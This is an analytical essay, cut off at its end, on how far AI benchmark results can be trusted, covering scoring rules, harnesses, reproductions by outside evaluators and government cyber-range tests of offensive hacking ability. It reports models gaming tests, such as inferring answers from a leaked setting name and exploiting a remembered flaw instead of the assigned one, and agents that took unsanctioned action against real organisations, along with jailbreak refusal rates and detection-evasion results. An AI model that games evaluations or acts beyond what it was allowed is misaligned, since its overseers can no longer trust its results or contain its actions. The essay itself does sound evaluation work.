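The scoring rule can change a benchmark result even when the model's work is the same. AutomationBench tests agents on business workflows in simulated applications. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for each completed objective, but no credit for a workflow in which the agent breaks one of the rules. Astra scores 68.5% by this method, and 41.6% if only workflows with every objective completed count. OpenAI reports 41.4%, so it presumably uses the stricter rule. The two evaluators therefore agree almost exactly, though a reader who compared 41.4% with 68.5% might suspect that one of them had made a serious mistake.

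Evaluators also replace graders that don't work well. SEC-Bench Pro asks models to find vulnerabilities in browser engines. OpenAI concluded that the public grader couldn't reliably detect whether a model had found the intended flaw, which limited how high scores could go. It added a second AI agent that reviews the model's work and tests whether repairing the intended code stops the attack, and it told the benchmark's maintainer about the change. The new grader is probably better, but its scores aren't comparable with those from the public one. Similarly, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a version 4.1 with the same 66 tasks and updated checks on the solutions.

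Lastly, developers choose which other models to compare with their own, and under what conditions. For ExploitGym, a test of writing attacks, OpenAI's scores for Claude Fable come from Claude Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. On a test of health advice, OpenAI let Claude Opus 5 answer whenever Fable 5.1 refused, and included those answers in the Fable 5.1 column. OpenAI left Fable out of three biology and chemistry tests because the model refuses most of the questions. These are sensible ways to handle refusals, but a reader who skips the footnotes will assume that each column of the table shows a single product that customers can use.

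### Epoch AI's check of GPQA scores

With so many choices, developers have plenty of room to flatter their models. Epoch AI tested whether they do so on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. From models released between 2023 and 2025, it took the best one from each of eight developers that it had also tested itself. It then compared the developers' scores with its own:

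| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch AI's standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
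| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is larger than one standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is rare. Mistral published no GPQA score of its own, so Epoch AI used a third party's score that Mistral had endorsed. That leaves seven self-reported results.

The study rules out large exaggerations better than small ones. With these standard errors, a developer would have to overstate its score by roughly 4 to 6 points before the test flagged it. The test is probably also too lenient, because most of the standard error seems to come from which questions are in the set, and that affects both scores equally if the developer uses the same 198 questions. Six of the seven self-reported scores are higher than Epoch AI's, and the average difference across all seven is 1.1 points,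 or about two questions. A slightly better prompt or reporting the best of a few runs could explain that. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, but it is a reason not to treat a one-point lead as meaningful.

GPQA is also a favourable case for reproducing developers' scores, because an evaluator needs little more than a prompt, the questions and the answer key. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and randomness settings with one OpenAI model, scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Developers also know that outsiders will re-run such a popular benchmark. Epoch AI cautions that the result may not carry over to other tests.

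Outsiders' scores can be wrong too. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA through different hosting companies and got different scores for the same model. Some hosts cut answers short, returned empty ones or refused requests because of rate limits. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI considers such faults the biggest source of evaluation errors, and they are worse for new models. If an outsider's score for an open model is low in the week of its release, a hosting fault is at least as likely an explanation as exaggeration by the developer.

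### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games and has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize ran both tests on the same set of games, and only the harness and the effort setting differed. With the second harness, the effort setting hardly mattered.

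With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself, while the Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning set to "none", compared with 62.7% with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The better memory also reduced the cost, from $26,098 for the 62.7% run to $18,817 for the 99.9% run.

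OpenAI had already noticed the effect on its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how staff investigated the model's poor results. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

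The 99.9% score is the better guide to what OpenAI's customers would get, because ChatGPT and Codex use the same memory features. The Standard harness gives every model the same plain interface, so ARC Prize intends it for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, with labels.

The individual scores were accurate, but comparing them across harnesses was misleading. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol, with a footnote that Astra used OpenAI's own settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Astra is still far ahead, but by 55 points instead of 92, so the change of harness accounts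 for about 40% of the apparent improvement.

### Terminal-Bench in different hands

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 difficult tasks that an agent carries out through the command line. OpenAI published scores for several models in its launch post. Artificial Analysis ran each task three times and averaged the results. Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested the two OpenAI models in Codex.

| Model | OpenAI's table (%) | Artificial Analysis, index run (%) | Artificial Analysis, in Codex (%) |
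|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 59.1 | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8 | 52.0 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6 | 49.0 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3 | 39.9 | 37 |

For Astra, the outside score is 1.2 points higher than OpenAI's own. That is less than one task, since each of the 66 tasks is worth 1.5 points. Chance alone could move an average of three runs by up to about 3.5 points (one standard error), so the difference needs no other explanation. Artificial Analysis's own two scores for Astra differ by more than 1.2 points.

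OpenAI's table puts both Claude models almost 4 points higher than Artificial Analysis does. Largely because of this, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 2.1 points in OpenAI's table but by 7.1 points in the independent one. The row has no footnote giving the source of the Claude scores. If OpenAI took them from Anthropic, they probably reflect a harness that suits Claude, but the difference could also be partly noise. Either way, OpenAI published a comparison less favourable to itself than the independent one.

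Scores on an older version of the benchmark vary in the same way. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported score for Sol as 88.8%. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, an independent run with a harness called Terminus 2, gives Sol 85.77%, a difference of about three tasks out of 89. R&D World also lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 84.3% in OpenAI's figures and 88.0% with the harness that Anthropic used. Mythos 5 therefore trails Sol by either 4.5 or 0.8 points, depending on the harness.

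These cases suggest that outsiders can usually roughly reproduce the scores developers publish on well-known public benchmarks. The remaining differences are a point or two on question-and-answer tests. On agentic tests, differences of a few points are normal, and a feature such as memory can add far more. When a developer's score and an outsider's differ by 10 points or more, it makes sense to compare the harness, the version and the scoring rule before suspecting dishonesty. This evidence doesn't cover internal benchmarks, which outsiders usually can't re-run. Developers may be just as careful with those, but they wouldn't be doing so for fear of being caught.

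### When everyone agrees on a faulty test

A successful re-run shows that a score is reproducible, but the test may still be bad. In 2026, OpenAI audited two popular coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and found many faulty tasks. If a task's automatic check rejects a correct solution, the developer and any outsider who uses the same check will get matching results that underrate the model.

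The same applies to wrong answer keys. Baack and colleagues cite a July 2025 review of Humanity's Last Exam in which FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that published research directly contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. This doesn't seem to have deterred developers, since more than 60% of the mentions of the benchmark in the 2025 announcements came after the review.

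Because of errors like these, scores above a certain point are evidence of contamination rather than ability. If the key is wrong for 10% of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%, whoever runs the test. A model that scores 97% must have given many of the same wrong answers as the key, which is hard to do without having seen the key or learned from the same mistaken sources.

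Tests can also leak their answers. OpenAI has retired a biology test in which the model had to decide which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one was always correct, but the model wasn't supposed to know that. Some interim versions of Astra worked it out from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true". OpenAI found this by reading records of the model's work. An outsider who re-ran the same files would have reproduced the leak, and might not have noticed it from the scores alone.

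OpenAI retired a second biology test for a different reason. The test scored DNA designs using predictions from another AI model, BPNet, rather than laboratory results. A stronger model might have scored higher by reproducing BPNet's errors, and re-running the test would not have revealed this.

### A close reading of two cyber scores

OpenAI's launch post reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 78.5% and 30.3% for Sol. Both benchmarks test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. The system card explains why Astra scored so much lower on ExploitGym.

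ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, OpenAI gives the model the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug, the patch that fixed it, the project's history up to the fix, working copies of the program with and without the flaw, and debugging tools. The model doesn't have to find the flaw, and it can study the fix to see what was wrong, but it doesn't get an example attack. The target keeps many of V8's normal defences, but it is not a complete browser.

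The scoring is generous as well. An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to making the program run code of the attacker's choice. OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw. If any attempt achieves full code execution, the flaw scores 100%. Otherwise it scores the share of the 16 signs that the five attempts produced between them. The benchmark's designers intended this method, and OpenAI describes it clearly. But Astra could have earned its perfect score with 41 successful attempts out of 205, one for each flaw. It probably did much better, since it also scored 100% at the lowest effort tested. Sol's 78.5% includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of flaws that Sol exploited.

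ExploitGym is stricter and much larger. It has 869 challenges: 502 in ordinary C and C++ programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model again gets the source materials and a description of the flaw, plus an input that triggers it. It has to build an exploit and use it to retrieve a secret string from a separate machine. A second AI agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. The model gets no partial credit. OpenAI capped tokens, dropped the benchmark's six-hour time limit for its own two models, and used an offline version of the test, partly to reduce cheating.

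Astra's 42.4% corresponds to about 368 challenges, and Sol's 30.3% to about 263. With this many challenges, the gap is around five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This is stronger evidence that Astra is better than Sol at writing exploits than the ExploitBench result is. Astra has reached the top of the ExploitBench scale, so that test can no longer measure how much better it is or whether a later model improves on it.

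OpenAI ran both tests without its production safeguards, so the scores don't apply to the product it released in September 2026. OpenAI says the public version refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit.

In the card, OpenAI also warns that the perfect score may be too high because Astra had seen old vulnerabilities before the test, presumably in its training data. In one task, Astra received the details of a V8 flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used that to take control of the program. This is impressive, and a real attacker might do the same against an unpatched system. But the task was meant to test whether Astra could exploit the flaw it was given, and Astra succeeded by remembering a published one. ExploitGym uses a second agent to reject this kind of success.

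To deal with the problem, OpenAI built the test of 20 recent flaws mentioned earlier, all disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%. Memory alone doesn't explain the drop, because the new test also requires full code execution, including against official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI says some of the flaws may not allow it. Sol's score also fell, from 78.5% to 11.5%, even with the looser limits. The new test is clearly harder for both models, and OpenAI's results don't separate the extra difficulty from the loss of familiar material. As a single number for Astra's ability to exploit flaws it hasn't seen, 39.0% is a better starting point than 100%.

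## Outside tests of cyber capability in simulated networks

Astra's 39.0% on recent Chrome flaws measures its skill at one part of an attack, turning a flaw into a working exploit. To take over a company's network, an attacker also has to find a way in, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and recover when a step fails. AISI builds cyber ranges to test whether a model can do all of this without help.

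### Why single tasks gave way to ranges

AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023, first by questioning them in a chat window and later with capture-the-flag tasks. By April 2026, even the hardest of these were becoming easy. No model had completed an expert-level task before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. A more basic problem, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, is that each task tests a skill in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks.

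Chaining steps together makes a large difference to the score. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't retry would complete a 32-step attack only 19% of the time (0.95³²). To complete the attack half the time, it would need to get each step right 97.9% of the time. Real agents can retry most steps, so their success rates on a range fall less steeply than this. Still, two models that look almost equal on single tasks can differ a lot on a long attack.

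A failure on a range is harder to interpret, though. As The Decoder notes, it doesn't show whether the model lacked a security skill or couldn't keep a long plan going. Single tasks are better for telling which it was, and AISI still runs both kinds of test.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In the range called The Last Ones, the model attacks a small, weakly defended corporate network. It has to complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI built a vulnerable route into the network for the model to find. The network has no active defenders, and the model faces no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

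Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's lead came mostly from its three complete runs, which account for 96 of its roughly 220 total steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly above Opus 4.6's average.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks on its own, once given access to them. AISI declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

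Cooling Tower, another AISI range, simulates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview didn't complete it, but the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range and never properly reached the machinery.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Yellow gives 3 of 10 on The Last Ones for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while gentic.news gives 2 of 10, perhaps from an earlier round of tests. (There is a similar discrepancy on single tasks. gentic.news puts Mythos Preview at 68.6% on expert-level tasks, not the 73% in AISI's April post.)

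By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones on average, so the range was no longer much use for telling the best models apart. In April, AISI had written that ranges without defences would soon be too easy, and that it planned to build hardened ones with monitoring and incident response.

### Zero Energy

AISI published the results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, on 1 December 2026. AISI spent five months building the range with the security company SpecterOps, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

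The fictional company's network has three separate Active Directory forests, for corporate systems, management and research. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is a self-contained set of them, so an attacker who controls one forest doesn't automatically control the next. According to Help Net Security, the defences include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that detects and blocks suspicious activity on individual machines). The model must recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator. A hash is the scrambled form in which Windows stores a password, and attackers can often log in with the hash itself.

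The most important difference between Zero Energy and The Last Ones is that AISI planted a route to the goal in The Last Ones but not in Zero Energy. A model that solves Zero Energy has therefore found a route its designers missed. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the technical report on Zero Energy, gives the aim as testing whether a model can discover an attack path in a network whose security design has been reviewed by specialists. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, from a second-hand summary, that the NCSC found no complete path to the goal.

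AISI gave the models the objective but no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra reached it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra reached it in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never reached it. AISI reports that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

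The five hours in Constantin's headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run is a better guide to the usual time and cost. It took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI hadn't expected any publicly available model to complete Zero Energy in 2026, according to Diario TI. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that AISI raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but models still improved faster than it predicted. AISI's surprise is some evidence that it didn't knowingly build an easy range, but not that the range was as hard as AISI thought, and in one respect the range was easier.

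### What ten or twelve runs can show

Long runs are slow and expensive, so AISI's samples are small. An exact 95% interval (statisticians call it a Clopper–Pearson interval) gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end is the rate *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 2.5% of the time:

*p*¹² = 0.025, so *p* = 0.735

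For 3 successes in 10 runs, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the success rate at which three or more successes would happen 2.5% of the time. The upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would happen 2.5% of the time.

| Range | Model | Runs completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
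| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (Yellow's figure) | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (gentic.news's figure) | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and the first version in 3 of 10, which is weak evidence that the newer one is better. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. AISI would need roughly 42 runs of each version to detect a real difference between 30% and 60% with reasonable reliability. The newer version is probably better, though, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which the first one didn't.

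For the same reason, gentic.news's claim that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview is too strong. Even with a tie at 3 of 10, one model could be several times as reliable as the other.

The gap between the Astra models and Sol on Zero Energy is far too large to be chance, even if Sol had only three runs. If 12 successes and three failures were distributed at random among 15 runs, the probability that all three failures would be Sol's is 1 in 455.

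GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both have perfect records, so success rate doesn't distinguish them. Counting GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run as a failure would lower the bottom of its interval to 62%, which hardly affects the comparison. But GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third as long as GPT-6 Astra and cost about 40% as much.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but AISI didn't measure it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models, and AISI expects to test other companies' models later. Mythos Preview's results come from easier ranges, so they don't show how it or its successor, Mythos 5, would do on Zero Energy.

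The intervals also account only for variation between runs on one network. Twelve successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on Zero Energy, but the claim that it can break into hardened networks in general rests on a sample of one network. By the same formula, one success in one try gives a lower limit of 2.5%. Testing on a second hardened range with a different design would therefore add much more evidence for the general claim than another 12 runs on Zero Energy.

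### Conditions that helped or hindered the models

AISI lists many ways Zero Energy differed from a real attack. Most made the models' task easier, but some made it harder.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on success, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards off | Higher than a member of the public would achieve |
| Automated endpoint protection, but no security team | Higher |
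| Some Windows protections off, including Credential Guard | Higher |
| Security patches from before September 2026 | Higher, probably by a little |
| Router error that exposed internal systems | Higher |
| A single narrow goal | Higher, since the attacker didn't have to steal data or stay hidden |
| Small network without cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |
| No internet access | Lower |
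| No human helping the model | Lower |
| Limited budget and tools | Lower |

The router error is the most awkward of these for AISI. The models were supposed to start outside the protected network and break into its outward-facing machines first. But the router let them forge connections that appeared to come from inside, so they could contact internal services and the servers that control accounts without compromising anything first, though they still had no login credentials. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI describing this position as "assumed compromise", security testers' term for starting from the premise that an attacker is already inside.

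Zero Energy therefore shows what the models can do from inside a network, but not how often they would get in. The result is still worrying because attackers often get inside networks by other means, such as tricking an employee. The set-up error also weakens the claim that the models found a route through a design with no known way in, because the error provided part of that route. It presumably affects the comparison with Sol less, because Sol faced the same network. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting positions separately.

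AISI also turned off Credential Guard, which didn't work well with the range's nested virtual machines, and this may matter too. Credential Guard keeps password hashes and similar secrets in a protected area that even someone with control of the machine can't easily read. Attackers often move through a Windows network by collecting such secrets from one machine after another, so turning it off removes an obstacle they would meet in many modern companies.

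The lack of a security team probably matters more. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, long enough for an alert team to notice an intruder and disconnect machines. Other evidence suggests that the Astra models' ability to hide has improved much less than their ability to attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes tasks on evading detection, on which GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%. Astra succeeded every time on the suite's two other kinds of task, which were simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws. The suite has only 22 tasks, so the evasion figures are rough, but they give no reason to assume that a model that beats an undefended range would also evade people watching for it.

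Because of the network's size and tidiness, the test could overstate or understate how well a model would do against a real organisation. Most organisations now rely on cloud services for identity and security, which Zero Energy doesn't have and which a model would need other skills to attack. But many also have forgotten servers, badly managed accounts and employees who click on malicious links. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

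AISI also blocked internet access, so the models could not download tools and documentation that would be available to a real attacker. It had allowed access in earlier range tests for realism, until agents it was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### Budget and harness

The token limit substantially affects the result. AISI found a 59% improvement from a larger budget, and Mythos Preview's performance on The Last Ones was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

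Zero Energy's published costs help show how much a low token limit could hide. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. At that rate, its fastest run, which cost about $50, used roughly 22 million. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, as it did with some older models on The Last Ones, GPT-6.2 Astra might well have failed all 12. Its score would then have matched Sol's, and readers would have concluded that neither model could do the job.

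GPT-6 Astra's runs cost even more. If its tokens were priced about the same, the median run used close to 190 million, so more than half of its successes would have been failures under the 100-million limit that AISI applied to Mythos Preview. Sol's failures on Zero Energy also occurred at a particular budget, and a larger one might have produced some successes, though Sol would have to improve a great deal to close the gap.

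Unequal token limits also make older models look worse. In the April results for The Last Ones, AISI ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each with up to 100 million tokens. Three older models (Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and Sonnet 4.5) got 15 runs at up to 10 million and five at up to 100 million. The two oldest never got more than 10 million. AISI plots progress against tokens used, which allows a fair comparison at any given token count, but ranking models by their best results would mix differences in ability with differences in token use. AISI has since reported that raising the limit also changes how fast frontier cyber capability appears to advance.

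Token limits also vary for narrow tasks. AISI says it allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt in its comparison of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). It allowed 50 million for its April figures on expert-level tasks, including Mythos Preview's 73%, so scores from the two exercises shouldn't be compared.

The harness, which is the software around the model, matters more as runs get longer. A run of 73 million tokens is far more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness has to select what to keep, which is why GPT-5.5 did better with a condensed history. A model that no longer has a record of which passwords it tried on an earlier machine will waste effort or get stuck, however much it knows about Windows.

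AISI says that better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could all improve on its results. Diario TI reports that AISI regards its findings on Zero Energy as a floor. That is right for the models' ability to solve this range, since they could still match their score of 12 out of 12 faster and at lower cost. The result isn't necessarily a floor for attacks on real companies, because the missing defenders and the router error make it likely to overstate how well the models would do there.

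### FrontierCyber

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and Sol for OpenAI on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Zero Energy, by contrast, uses many runs on one network. Each FrontierCyber challenge has a goal that Irregular can verify, such as running code on the target. Irregular doesn't plant flaws, so the model may have to find a new one or work out how to exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

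Astra solved 86 of the challenges (38%) and Sol solved 34 (15%). The exact 95% intervals are 32% to 45% for Astra and 11% to 20% for Sol, so sampling error can't explain the gap. Because the sample consists of different targets, these results are a better basis than Zero Energy for estimating how either model would do against an unfamiliar system.

Irregular also groups the challenges by how hard it predicted they would be:

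| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 63 |
| Medium | 15 | 30 |
| Hard | 17 | 39 |
| Elite | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty labels are a poor guide to which challenges models can solve. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Astra now solves 39% of Hard challenges, but that figure doesn't show what level of difficulty it has reached. The Elite label is more informative, since neither model solved any Elite challenges.

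Some of the choices made in FrontierCyber also favor the models. Irregular explains in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it reports results from the harness that did best. This is reasonable for measuring capability, but picking the highest of several scores lets luck raise each reported score slightly. In one browser challenge, Irregular also turned off the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. Astra took control of the browser's JavaScript engine, but in an ordinary browser an attacker would have needed another flaw to get out of the sandbox.

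Astra did much better than Sol on both FrontierCyber and Zero Energy, but the gap was larger on Zero Energy. Astra solved about 2.5 times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, and it always completed Zero Energy, which Sol never did. Much of that difference probably comes from the all-or-nothing scoring of a range, which can make a steady improvement in skill look like a sudden jump. In a 32-step chain without retries, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 3% of the time, while a model with 99.5% accuracy per step finishes 85% of the time. The gap on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's own test of multi-stage attacks, falls in between, with average success of 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra.

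Irregular found no comparable jump from GPT-5.5 to Sol, one generation earlier. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that Sol did, and each success cost about the same or slightly more with Sol. The improvement from Sol to Astra therefore looks like a real acceleration in OpenAI's models, at least on these tests. Irregular, AISI and OpenAI all found the improvement using different tasks.

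### Kimi K3 and other open-weight models

Safeguards greatly limit what the public can do with Astra. They are much less effective for open-weight models, because anyone who has the files can remove the safeguards. AISI and CAISI therefore have a particular reason to measure such models' cyber abilities. In a preliminary joint assessment in July 2026, AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading closed American models.

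That finding ranks K3 against other models but doesn't check any score that Moonshot published, so it can't show whether Moonshot reports its results fairly. A joint conclusion by two governments is also weaker confirmation than two separate tests would be.

In another study, AISI estimated how far open-weight models were behind closed ones. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two other Chinese models, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap also varied by test. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models of four months before, but on The Last Ones open models were about seven months behind. A larger gap would be expected on a long chain of steps, because small differences in reliability compound. AISI adds that it hadn't tuned its tests for the open models, so it may slightly underrate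 them.

### Does Zero Energy support the "Critical" rating?

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity three months before AISI published its results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says either of two conditions is enough for that rating. The first is that the model can find and develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new end-to-end strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

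OpenAI's own evidence mostly concerns the first condition. It cites Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which memorization may have inflated, and a follow-up test on recent flaws, in which Astra used two that were previously unknown. The strongest evidence comes from expert-led assessments, in which Astra built one chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

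This result is impressive, but it involves only a browser and an operating system, and the definition requires "many" systems. OpenAI also doesn't say in that account how much the experts contributed. Its summary of the threshold describes a model that works without a person guiding each step, which is a looser standard than working without human intervention.

Zero Energy provides evidence on the second condition, for which OpenAI had offered less. AISI gave the models only the goal, and they devised methods that AISI hadn't seen in its ranges before. Constantin reports that AISI thinks the results support OpenAI's rating for both Astra models. Because AISI designed the test and OpenAI had already published its rating for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can't have chosen Zero Energy to make that rating look right.

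How strongly Astra's success supports a Critical rating depends on how likely a model below Critical would be to solve the same range. The only evidence on that is Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, one level lower. Sol failed every time, so the range does separate Astra from at least one High model. But Sol may be well below the Critical threshold, and a model just short of it might also have solved a range with a faulty router and no defenders. Suppose, for illustration, that a Critical model would have a 95% chance of solving Zero Energy and a model just short of Critical would have a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 2.4, which would raise a reader's probability that Astra is Critical from 50% to about 70%.

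Irregular, by contrast, concluded that the capabilities it saw didn't extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The apparent conflict with OpenAI's conditions, both of which require hardened systems or targets, probably arises because AISI, OpenAI and Irregular use "hardened" differently. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened even though Credential Guard was off, OpenAI applies the term to a browser and an operating system that Astra broke, and Irregular seems to reserve "fully hardened" for targets on which no attack worked. OpenAI's definition doesn't set a standard for deciding which use is right.

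On this evidence, Astra's rating is reasonable as a precaution but not proven. For the first condition, there is good evidence of ability but little evidence of breadth. For the second, there is one strong result, from a single network where the model had a head start. That is probably enough for a decision about safeguards, since treating a Critical model as High would be more dangerous than treating a High model as Critical, but it would be a poor basis for telling companies that their defences no longer work.

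Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's results, that progress in AI changes the risks for all organisations. But according to Infosecurity Magazine, he also cautions that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. The caution deserves some weight because the NCSC, whose job is to persuade organisations to improve their security, could easily have left it out.

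Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. That doesn't follow from Zero Energy alone, but it fits the results on The Last Ones, where a much weaker model than Astra sometimes took over a poorly defended network. He also expects open-weight models comparable to Astra during 2027, based on AISI's estimates of how far such models lag. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

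## Tests of safeguards: refusal rates, attack budgets and expert red teams

AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards before it ran GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. The public gets the model with its safeguards on, so the danger from public use depends largely on how hard those safeguards are to defeat. OpenAI's main evidence is that Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both numbers are probably accurate, but they don't measure how likely a real attacker is to fail.

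### The layers of protection

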